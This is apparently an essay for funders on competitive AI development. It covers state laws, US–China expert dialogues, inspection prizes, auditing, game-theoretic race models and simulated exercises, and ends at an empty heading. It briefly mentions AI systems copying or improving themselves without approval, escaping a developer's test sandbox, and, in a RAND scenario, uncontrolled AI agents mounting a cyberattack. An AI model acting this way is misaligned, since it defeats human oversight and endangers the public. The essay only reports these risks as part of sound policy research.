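Opponents of state AI rules have a lot of money. Meta planned to put $20 million into a California super PAC and $45 million into another for state contests, according to the Los Angeles Times. Leading the Future's non-profit arm wants Congress to override state AI laws altogether, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing federal lawyers to challenge such laws in court.

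California's and New York's laws don't bind all rivals equally. A start-up with huge investments but no sales is exempt from the main duties, and neither state can do much about a Chinese developer that does no business there. California's law also holds each company to its own framework, so a developer that promises a month of tests breaks the law if it skips them, while a competitor that promises only "appropriate" tests has nearly complete freedom. Specific promises therefore carry more legal risk, which gives a careful company's lawyers a reason to recommend vaguer ones.

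The laws still make it harder to abandon a promise quietly, because a California developer that changes its framework must publish the new version and justify the change. But companies that already had frameworks were already doing most of what the laws require. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is about 0.006% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so a developer that obeys is probably more worried about its reputation than the fine.

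### Talks between American and Chinese experts

US state laws cannot reassure American companies about competition from China. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists for unofficial talks. The Safe AI Forum, a small non-profit that relies on philanthropic grants, organises them. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of computer science's Turing Award, have been among the hosts. The group met near Oxford in October 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and in Shanghai in July 2025.

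In Beijing the participants agreed on several red lines. For example, no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, and none should help people build weapons of mass destruction. The first of these still allows a company to use AI to build better AI under human supervision. In Venice the participants asked governments to prepare for AI emergencies and to fund independent research on verification. The signatories spoke for themselves, and their statements don't bind any company or government.

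After the dialogues began, American and Chinese diplomats held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. It is hard to credit the dialogues with either step. Biden and Xi had agreed to hold the Geneva talks at a summit in November 2023, a few weeks after the first dialogue. The nuclear commitment is closer to the subject of another series of meetings, in which the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University had discussed military AI since 2019. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, took part in both series, so even a minister who remembered hearing an idea from her might not know which series it came from.

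The dialogues may have had more influence inside China. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who signed the Beijing statement, advises the Chinese government. If officials there worry more about losing control of AI because scientists they trust have endorsed the concern, the talks could have made a later agreement easier without affecting its wording. This is plausible but unproven, though a released draft or an official's memoir could confirm it.

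Talks are also cheap. The Astralis Foundation, whose grantees, according to Manifund, include the Singapore AI Safety Hub and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, spent modest sums in its first 18 months. A small chance of helping two governments reach an agreement could justify that spending. But the same argument would justify almost any meeting, so donors need some sign of progress, such as participants who come back with more authority to speak for their governments.

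### A prize for inspecting a rival

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting what it calls "Independently Supervised and Peer-Assisted" inspections between frontier developers. The inspections would look for security dangers before a model's release, such as a leak from the laboratory or a model escaping the closed environment where developers test it. Jaan Tallinn has promised $5 million, plus $1 for every $2 from other funders, up to another $5 million, so $10 million from others would bring the prize to its maximum.

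Competitors make useful inspectors because they know where a developer might cut corners, and few academics have trained a frontier model. But competitors also have an incentive to steal ideas or exaggerate a flaw to delay a rival's product. An independent supervisor is supposed to limit both risks.

The cash itself should make little difference. In the model of two countries described earlier, when the shared loss from hurrying is 3, each player takes precautions only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will. If a prize adds *s* to the payoff of a player that takes precautions and submits to inspection, the required confidence falls to (2 − *s*)/3. An *s* of 0.1 would lower it from about 67% to 63%. Even that overstates the prize's effect, because $20 million is only about 0.12% of Anthropic's revenue in one quarter.

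An inspection could do much more by making each developer more confident that the other is careful. If both are confident enough, they can take precautions without being paid to. The prize is mainly useful for getting the first inspection to happen. It could cover legal and staff costs and help employees who already want an inspection make the case to their managers. If the first inspection goes well, a developer that refuses a second may look as if it has something to hide.

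Delaney points out in *AI safety prizes* that a prize can fail by paying for something that would have happened anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025 without a prize. That exercise doesn't make the prize redundant, because it was much less intrusive than an inspection of unreleased models and security systems, but it suggests that a mild inspection would be easy to arrange. Two companies could agree on one, publish a favourable report and collect the money, so a demanding definition of an inspection matters more than a larger prize.

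The essay *AI safety prizes* also argues that prizes suit problems where nobody can predict the winner and a good solution is easy to recognise. But only a handful of companies could win this prize, and outsiders would find it hard to judge whether an inspection was thorough, especially if the report has to stay secret. Upfront grants might work better, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund says it will consider them for planned inspections.

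Secrecy could make the inspection scheme unworkable. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes the problem in terms of the facts that the model's owner and the evaluator each need to keep private and the facts each needs from the other. Inspection becomes difficult when one side needs what the other must hide. A developer wants to protect its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. The inspector wants to hide some of its test questions, because a developer that knew them could train the model to pass. The conflict is especially serious between direct competitors, since a security inspector may need to see the systems that give a developer its lead.

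Competition law is a further obstacle, because rivals that share plans before a release could be accused of collusion, particularly if the inspection ends with both agreeing to wait. The prize's scope also limits how much it can ease the race. A model can be fully secure in its sandbox and still be released after a rushed month of testing. Better security also weakens one of the reasons to slow down.

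### Auditors, chips and data centres

Professional auditors could avoid some of the problems that arise between competitors. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded the non-profit AVERI to press for independent safety audits (Kahn 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to check a developer's claims using deep, secure access to non-public information.

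AVERI has tried part of this with Google. The pilot used attestation, in which hardware produces a signed record of what ran on it, so that an auditor can test a model without seeing its weights. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), this added less than 5% to the computing needed, and the main expense was legal agreements and code review. But Google's own services signed and checked the record, so an auditor who doesn't trust Google can't fully trust the result. The model was small enough to run on one chip, and the partners published their method but no score. The pilot still went further than a 2024 demonstration with Anthropic and the British institute, where GPT-2, a model from 2019, was used as a stand-in.

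Rival states would need something stronger, because neither would accept the other's word about its hardware. If they agreed to limit the size of training runs, each would have to know where the other's chips were and what they had computed, without learning how to copy its models. Zero-knowledge proofs can help show what the chips computed. Such a proof certifies mathematically that a computation was done correctly and reveals nothing else about it. Producing one used to take many orders of magnitude longer than running the model. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes two years of work that has narrowed this gap enough to make real-time proofs for frontier models plausible in the coming years. It also describes efforts to prove how much computing went into training.

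Recomputation is simpler. The developer keeps a log of its work, and the inspector picks entries at random and runs them again on a trusted machine. If 2% of the entries are false and the inspector checks 100, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. But this method can't find work that was never logged. A state that wanted to cheat would do it in a data centre it hadn't declared, and finding the centre takes satellites, records of chip sales or informants.

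Donors can pay to develop these methods, but testing them requires chips and data centres. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes that the American government's testing body and industry jointly lead a consortium to build verification technology. It would have shared hardware for testing and prizes funded by philanthropists. Raising the prize money would be easier than meeting the other conditions. Chipmakers would have to open up their designs, and China would have to be able to examine the result, since it has no reason to trust a device that only Americans have checked.

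## What formal models predict

In a formal model, a researcher can change one condition, such as the cost of precautions or the hostility between rivals, keep everything else the same, and work out what rational competitors would do. Case histories can't show how developers would have behaved under different conditions. On the whole, the models' results are favourable to rules and agreements that bind every competitor. They are mixed for cheaper safety and public measurement, which account for most of the money in the large grants on record.

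### How much safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *x* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is *x* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

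Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can let it win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the rival, or overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*, which is worth about *s* − *D*. The rival lets the leader win only if *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give this formula for the winning team.

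If *D* is 0.2 and enmity, *e*, is 0.8, the leader's safety level is 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75%. The rival's expected payoff is 0.05 whether it holds back or overtakes. If enmity halves to 0.4, the leader's safety level rises to 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to developers that promise to share very large profits, which makes losing less bad. Before two firms know which is ahead, each expects a payoff of (1 − *e*/2) times the average level of safety. Both therefore gain from anything that makes the race safer, and such promises are probably easier to get before a clear leader emerges.

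In the 2013 model, each unit of safety always reduces capability by one unit. A simple extension, which is not in the paper, lets that reduction vary. Let *c* be the capability lost per unit of safety. (In the two-country model described earlier, *c* was the shared loss from hurrying.) The score becomes *x* − *cs*, and the rival must cut its safety to just below *s* − *D*/*c* to overtake. The leader can then choose *s* = *D*/(*ce*), up to a maximum of 1. Halving *c* from 1 to 0.5 raises safety from 0.25 to 0.5, the same gain as halving enmity.

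The gain also depends on who gets the cheaper method. Still with *D* at 0.2 and *e* at 0.8, the same reasoning gives these results:

| Who can use a method that halves the cost of safety | Leader's safety |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.25 |
| Only the rival | 0.22 |
| Both teams | 0.50 |
| Only the leader | 0.67 |

Giving the method to the leader alone works best, because the leader can then maintain more safety while its rival still has to give up a lot of safety to overtake it. But a funder may not know which team will lead, and publishing the method is better than giving it to one team at random, which yields an average safety of 0.44.

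The model's main weakness is its assumption that capability is useful only for winning. In the example, the leader gives up 0.25 of its capability for safety whether *c* is 1 or 0.5, so the more efficient method only increases safety. A real company could accept a smaller gain in safety and build a more powerful product.

### Whether rivals should know each other's strength

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about teams' capabilities can make a race more dangerous. A leader that knows its rival is close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a moderate level of safety, because none can tell whether a rival is close.

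The table uses the paper's formulas for two teams. The second column gives the highest capability a team can have. When this maximum is high, capability matters more, and a team gains relatively little by skimping on safety.

| Enmity | Highest capability | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if each knows only its own capability | Risk if capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
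| 0.8 | 2 | 0% | 27% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0% | 52% | 35% |

In this model, risk is always lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, but funders can't create that condition because developers already know how good their own systems are. Funding public measurement is more like moving from private information (the fourth column) to public information (the fifth), which raises the risk in the first two rows and lowers it in the last two. With private information, a team takes risks only if its own capability is low, so if the winner took risks, every team was weak. With public information, even a very capable winner takes risks if the runner-up is close.

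The 2013 model leaves out luck, since the higher score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), the weaker of two states sometimes wins. How often depends on *m*, which measures how decisive a small lead is. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1 and 88% when *m* is 10.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is less dangerous than private information unless small leads are highly decisive. Publishing capabilities may show two states that they are far apart, so they compete less, or that they are close, so they cut safety drastically. The first effect is larger when luck matters more. They expect leads to be more decisive when a new technology is an improved version of an existing one. If AI progress comes mainly from enlarging and refining existing designs, that is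 a reason to be cautious about publishing the exact gap between two rivals.

Both models cover only how competitors react to learning about each other. They leave out the customers and regulators who could act on public measurements, so they aren't enough to judge whether funding a group like Epoch AI is a good idea overall. They do suggest that it matters what a grantee measures, because a test of whether an AI system's safeguards work gives a rival less reason to hurry than a precise ranking of who is ahead.

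### When cheaper safety invites more risk

When an activity becomes safer, people sometimes take more risks, which economists call risk compensation. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* applies the idea to AI. Suppose researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company. If the companies then release more powerful systems that they would previously have considered too dangerous, those systems may be as risky as the ones they released before.

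In a made-up example, a developer can release a modest model or a powerful one, and prefers the powerful one as long as the chance of disaster is at most 10%.

| Safety method | Risk of the modest model | Risk of the powerful model | What the developer releases | Risk it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 5% | 20% | Modest model | 5% |
| New method that halves the risk | 2.5% | 10% | Powerful model | 10% |
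| New method that cuts the risk by four-fifths | 1% | 4% | Powerful model | 4% |

The smaller improvement doubles the risk the developer takes, while the larger one reduces it. Both improvements would make a reckless developer safer, because it would have released the powerful model from the start and couldn't respond by taking more risk.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe find a similar pattern in a race between two states. The states' technical knowledge grows by chance over time, and the one behind may catch up. In each period, a state can wait until it understands the technology better, or it can use either a safer or a more capable version now. Better safety knowledge makes every version less dangerous but also tempts states to choose more capable ones, so the total risk can rise. Once the technology is safe enough, further safety improvements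 always reduce the risk.

Safety improvements start to reduce the total risk sooner when the states are more hostile, because hostile states are already willing to use the most dangerous versions. Funding for talks and funding for safety research could therefore interfere with each other. If talks make rivals less hostile, they become more careful, but a modest advance in safety research is then more likely to tempt them into risks they had been avoiding. Lower hostility never increases the risk in the model, so this isn't an argument against the talks.

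Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely that a safety improvement would raise the total risk in practice. This happens in its model only if the improvement works at every level of performance and the model uses a particular formula to determine who wins. It is more plausible that competition would offset part of the benefit.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how large that part might be. In the model, three developers divide their computing between customers, safety research and capability research, and a catastrophe caused by any one of them ruins all three. At the start, half their computing goes to capability research and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If safety research becomes 25% more productive and the developers keep to the same pace, the chance falls to 63%. But they respond by racing faster, so it falls only to 66%. For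 this and larger improvements, the faster race cancels 26–34% of the reduction in risk. On these numbers, safety research is still worth funding, but donors would get only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the benefit they would if developers didn't react.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a simpler model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to explain why safety research may not be enough. A developer is safe only while its most capable system stays within its safety range, the level of capability it can handle safely. Research extends that range, but the developer must also be willing to stop at the limit. A race makes stopping harder and leaves less time for research at each level of capability.

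### Subsidising computing, or one developer

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who buy computing power and split it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning the race, but a more capable system may be harder to make safe.

Whether cheaper computing reduces the risk of a disaster depends on three numbers: α, how quickly extra computing improves safety; β, how quickly it improves performance; and θ, how much harder better performance makes safety. If a developer doubles its computing for both safety and performance, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). When α and β are both 0.5, a θ of 2 gives a factor of 0.71, which makes the developer more dangerous, while a θ of 0.5 gives 1.19, which makes it safer. If θ is high enough, making computing more expensive for everyone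 reduces the risk.

A small subsidy for a single developer may make the race more dangerous, because the recipient's rivals cut back on safety to keep up. A sufficiently large one makes disaster very unlikely, since the rivals can hardly compete and the recipient can be careful without falling behind. Philanthropists can't afford to give anyone such a large lead over today's developers, but a government might be able to.

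Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising the developer that cares most about safety is reliably better than subsidising its competitor only under fairly narrow conditions. The recipient must believe that safety is much harder to achieve than its rival thinks, and the winner of the race must be the only developer able to cause a disaster. If the two disagree less about how hard safety is, subsidising the more careful one is often harmful. If they differ instead in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is often better to subsidise the less worried one. That developer becomes more careful once it feels secure in its lead, while its worried rival doesn't sacrifice much safety to catch up.

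These results don't fully support either side in the dispute over whether early investments in OpenAI and Anthropic made the race worse. They do show that investing in a careful developer can still be unsafe, because its competitors react too. However, Jensen and colleagues tested their claims on a computer with many combinations of numbers rather than proving them mathematically, so there may be exceptions. They also assume that the prize for winning is fixed. If more powerful AI is valuable in itself, even a developer with no serious rivals might keep hurrying.

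Funding that creates a new developer does worse in most of the models. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula for public information, adding a third team to a race between two raises the chance of disaster from 59% to 69% when enmity is 0.8 and the highest capability is 1. In Gan's calculations, the chance rises from 53% to 75%. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) hold the industry's total resources fixed and find that dividing them among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. In their model, if the market is large enough, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

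This counts against starting a safety-minded competitor, but none of these calculations includes the possibility that others follow the newcomer's example. In the 2013 paper, additional teams can even make the race safer when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters much more than skimping on safety, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

### Rewards and penalties

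The computer scientist The Anh Han and several colleagues model a race as a series of steps. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a team that ignores precautions avoids their cost and moves faster, but may suffer a disaster that affects only that team. In a later version, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), two careful teams finish together and share the prize.

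For example, suppose careless teams work one and a half times as fast, and each team cares only about how much of the prize it can expect per month of work. Two careless teams do better than two careful ones if each has less than a one in three chance of disaster. But a careless team facing a careful one wins the whole prize unless disaster strikes, so it does better than it would by being careful until the chance of disaster reaches two in three. Between these two levels, both teams would be better off if both were careful, but each is tempted to be careless. A penalty for carelessness is useful in that range, but at lower risk it only slows down work that was worth doing quickly.

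*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) adds penalties for careless teams and rewards for careful ones. It finds that strong penalties can make a race safer even when they are very inefficient, whereas in most models of cooperation a punishment has to hurt the offender much more than the punisher. Jensen and colleagues summarise the work as showing that both taxes and subsidies can reduce the risk, but only taxes can go too far and suppress useful innovation.

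Donors can pay for rewards themselves, but they can only help persuade governments to introduce penalties. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's prize for inspections is a small reward of this kind.

The main weakness of this work is that disasters in the original model harm only the careless team, whereas the disasters donors fear would also harm careful developers and the public. A careless developer would ignore much of the harm it caused, so it would be tempted to hurry even when that was bad for everyone. This would strengthen the case for penalties.

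### What happens when rivals can slow down together

Several papers from 2026 examine what it would take for all the competitors to slow down. In Gan's model, each of three developers decides whether to delay another month based on how much that would reduce the cumulative hazard, a measure of total danger that roughly equals the probability of catastrophe when the danger is small. A racing developer delays only if the month lowers the hazard by at least about 0.083. Of this, 0.075 comes from the better odds of winning the prize by not delaying, 0.005 from ignoring the danger to the other two developers, and 0.0025 from wanting profits sooner. If all three had to follow a common rule, delay wouldn't change anyone's odds of winning, so they would delay whenever another month lowered the hazard by at least 0.0025.

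In the model, racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts. If they all follow the rule that is best for them jointly, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%. If only one developer follows the rule, the other two reduce the share of computing they spend on capability research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That is about a quarter of the reduction achieved when all three follow it, which is discouraging for donors who hope to make a single developer more careful.

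Raising the share of computing devoted to safety from 5% to 25% at every developer does only slightly better, leaving the risk at 54%. In the White House Accord of September 2026, six AI and chip companies promised safety controls and audits but did not agree to any limit on speed. Gan therefore expects the accord to reduce the danger without slowing the race.

These numbers describe a hypothetical race and are not a forecast. The 75% comes from the judgement of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing developers spend half their computing on capability research and sets the strength of competition to match, so the model can't show that competition makes real developers hurry. If the initial chance of catastrophe is 25%, the common rule lowers it to 4%, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The model also leaves out foreign competitors, who could keep racing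 while American companies obeyed the rule.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, examine whether two firms could slow down without government intervention. The firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. They are in danger whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. Both firms race if the danger is low, and both keep pace with safety research out of self-interest if it is high. At levels in between, either outcome can sustain itself because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

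Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, but a race remains possible even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can. Restraint also becomes more likely when getting ahead of safety research is more dangerous. Research that makes more powerful systems safe may therefore help more than research that only limits the damage from unsafe ones. As in the two-country model, limiting the damage can lead firms to hurry.

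Hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour transparency about systems that developers use internally but haven't released. The model's main weakness is its assumption that firms know exactly how much capability is safe. Real developers disagree about that, and an overly optimistic one might race while believing it was keeping pace.

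*Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the same economists, looks more closely at detection and trust. In its model, a firm that stops can't start again, and the danger comes only from developing AI, so it ends when both firms stop. If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, and the risk eventually grows large enough compared with the profits, both stop at a definite point. If firms are slow to learn that the other has stopped, the race can continue until disaster strikes, because neither expects the other to notice its stop and follow in time.

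Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm worries that its rival will never stop. Both firms race until disaster if trust is low, and almost always stop if it is high. With moderate trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. This problem disappears if detection becomes fast enough. For funders, this means that trust-building talks and technology that reveals cheating work best together, and that a slow or unreliable inspection system could disappoint even if both sides accept it.

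Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, suggest a different kind of agreement, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. The state that is behind gives up the dangerous technology, and the leader shares other technology in return. Under the right conditions, both gain more from keeping the deal than from breaking it. But a leader has little reason to share with a rival that is almost level, so the deal would be hard to make in a close race.

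*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can lead a company to release AI too early to gain the advantages of being first, or to wait too long to learn from a rival's experience. Racing becomes more likely when companies' technologies are similar.

### What the models imply for funders

None of the five kinds of funding described at the start works in every model.

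| Kind of funding | When it reduces the danger | When it may fail or backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Making precautions easier | The improvement is large, or developers are already reckless | Careful developers respond by building riskier systems |
| Information for outsiders | Luck matters in the race, or rivals can respond to what they learn | A small lead is decisive and rivals discover they are close |
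| Influence inside developers | The developer has, or can get, a very large lead | The money creates a competitor or gives one a small boost |
| Rules | They bind every competitor | The danger is so low that delay costs more than it saves |
| Agreements that rivals can check | Rivals notice violations quickly and trust each other enough | Each side waits for the other to stop first |

Rules have the strongest support, partly because many of the models assume that competition is the problem. A rule that removes the competition works almost by definition, as long as everyone obeys it. The models don't include the cost of getting a law through Congress or the risk that it will protect large companies from new competitors. A donor with $10 million might still do more good by funding safety research, if the chance of getting a useful rule is small enough.

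The models differ on the effects of information partly because they treat time differently. In the older models, developers choose their level of safety once, so learning that a rival is close can only change that choice. In the models where developers can observe and respond to each other, information also lets them reward restraint. The second kind seems more realistic because real developers release AI systems repeatedly. But a race with one decisive finish would be closer to the first, and people disagree about whether AI will produce one. The models also differ on who takes the most risk. In the 2013 model, the danger comes from a leader under pressure. *Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds danger from a hostile state that is behind, and human players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* chose unsafe development more often when they were losing.

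No model measures how much a grant changes a developer's costs, or how hostile real competitors are, so it is impossible to calculate the effect of, say, the $160 million for Resolution. In the extended version of the 2013 model, if a grant halves the cost of safety and enmity is 0.8, a leader ahead by 0.05 raises its safety from about 0.06 to 0.13, and disaster remains very likely. A leader ahead by 0.4 raises its safety from 0.5 to 1, which eliminates the danger.

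## What simulated races show

Formal models can't show how cautious or suspicious real people would be in a race, so researchers have put people, and lately AI agents, into simulated ones. Some are facilitated games, in which officials or experts play governments and companies in a scenario set by the organisers. Others are controlled experiments, in which everyone follows fixed rules and the researchers change one condition between groups. The games are more realistic, but they have no control group, and whoever writes the rules strongly influences the outcome. None of the main exercises includes the test a donor would most want, which is to pay some players to be careful and compare them with players who get nothing.

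### Playing governments and companies

In the strategy game Intelligence Rising, players represent governments, including China's, and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build AI that would radically transform society. The game began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and became a more rigid tabletop game a year later. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and their colleagues drew lessons from 43 sessions between September 2020 and July 2024.

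In the simulations, racing seemed to make the world less stable, and international cooperation seemed crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

An independent party asked the three lead facilitators structured questions, which is better than having them write down whatever they remembered. But their answers describe patterns they noticed, which can't replace a count of how often teams chose safety over speed. The game's rules may also explain part of the result. If a game makes uncoordinated development dangerous, its players will learn that they need to cooperate, whether or not that is true of the real world. The sessions also can't show what a larger safety budget would have done, because that would require comparing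 sessions that differed only in the budget.

RAND runs shorter exercises about a single crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one in which the players advise the American president. They first learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and asks for government support. The outcome is what the players recommend, and the exercise has no score.

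The players often wanted to spend money to go faster. Many favoured capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some saw opportunities to give AI companies access to classified data. They also wanted the government to be able to check technical claims about AI for itself, which is much of what a testing institute does.

Players' recommendations about China depended on which danger worried them more. Those who were mainly afraid of falling behind wanted to speed up American progress or slow China's. Those who emphasised the risks of AI itself were more willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. This suggests that a funder could affect a government's choice by changing what its advisers believe about these dangers. However, the players already held their beliefs before the game. In a controlled version, researchers could give half the groups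 stronger evidence of danger and see whether their advice changed.

In another RAND scenario, run four times, AI agents that nobody controls carry out a cyberattack. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that players wanted faster analysis of AI and cyber incidents, sturdier infrastructure, and a detailed plan ready before the crisis. These measures limit the damage from an accident but give developers no reason to slow down.

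Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 two-hour sessions over about a year, covering nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per session. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now claims hundreds of simulations. Philanthropists help pay for the centre, so risk-mitigation funding has partly paid for its games. Testing whether the games change policy would require following officials who played and comparing them with similar officials who didn't.

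The AI Futures Project, which accepts donations, will run its tabletop exercise on request, according to its *About Us* page. A teaching guide to *AI 2027*, the group's best-known scenario, says that roughly 25 tabletop exercises went into developing the scenario. Because those exercises helped shape the scenario, they are not independent evidence that it is realistic.

Money plays a larger part in a game described by the trade publication Payload, in which players run AI companies and raise funds around the world. One player said his team lost out because the government had invested too little in AI models for biology, which had little commercial market, and too much in cybersecurity, which had a huge one. If he was right, public funders should look for work that the market won't fund. But this is one player's explanation of a loss, and it doesn't address whether anyone became more careful.

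### Patent races in the laboratory

Economists have for decades studied a simpler kind of race, the patent race, in which players invest in research over several rounds and the first to reach a target wins. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested an influential theory of such races and found only limited support for it. Leaders didn't invest more than followers who were fairly close behind. The theory had predicted that a widening gap would turn the race into something like a monopoly, but this didn't happen.

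In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) paired players at random and let some start ahead, some behind and some level. They also varied how far the players were from the target. Players invested most when tied, less when ahead and least when behind. Those who started behind were less likely to win.

If AI developers behave the same way, a grant or investment that helps a distant follower catch up with the leader could make both competitors try harder. That would strengthen the criticism of donors who backed new developers as a counterweight to the leader. Publishing research might have a similar effect, because players in the experiment invested more after a round in which they had gained knowledge from the other player's research. But these experiments measured effort in a patent race, which has no equivalent of skipping a safety test, and a company can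 try harder without being reckless.

### Safe and Unsafe choices

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han added danger to the race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited players online, and their main analysis covers 338 players in 172 pairs. Each player acted for a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more per round, whatever the rival did.

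The race lasted at least five rounds, with a one in five chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the expected length was nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

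The table applies these rules to a race of exactly nine rounds and gives a player's expected earnings in units.

| Player's choices | Rival's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once, otherwise Safe | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
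| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At the two higher levels of risk, two careful players do much better than two careless ones. But a single Unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival who always chooses Safe, and that choice adds only 10 percentage points to the chance of a setback, even when the maximum risk is 90%.

That may be why the players responded so little to it. After the first round, they chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and 56% when it was either 60% or 90%. Before the experiment, Domingos and Han registered a prediction that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but it failed. They also expected a player's general willingness to gamble to predict Unsafe choices, but it didn't.

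The rival's last move was a much better predictor. In a regression that also accounted for race position and the player's own last move, the odds of an Unsafe choice were more than twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either, the probability of choosing Unsafe would rise from 50% to about 70%. Domingos and Han found this in an exploratory analysis after their predictions had failed, and they warn against treating it as proof of causation.

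The evidence that falling behind makes people careless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed regression, each extra step behind was associated with about a third higher odds of choosing Unsafe, but only if both players had just chosen Safe. That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the regression left out the player's first choice (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated odds fell with each extra step behind.

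The rules also give losing players an unusually good reason to choose Unsafe. Only winners can suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of catching up earns an extra 1.4 units a round from Unsafe at no risk. This may explain why losing players in this game sometimes took more risk, while followers in the patent race, who had to spend money to catch up, invested less. Neither experiment closely matches the position of a real developer that is behind, which has to pay for its computing and can still cause an accident.

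The experiment came closest to testing penalties by varying the level of risk, since a setback takes away a winner's earnings much as a large fine would. Players were somewhat more careful at 60% risk than at 10%. But Domingos and Han added the 10% group later, and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. Regressions that allowed for nationality and for the influence of paired players on each other found no clear difference between the groups. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much more careful people would be without competition.

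### AI agents as players

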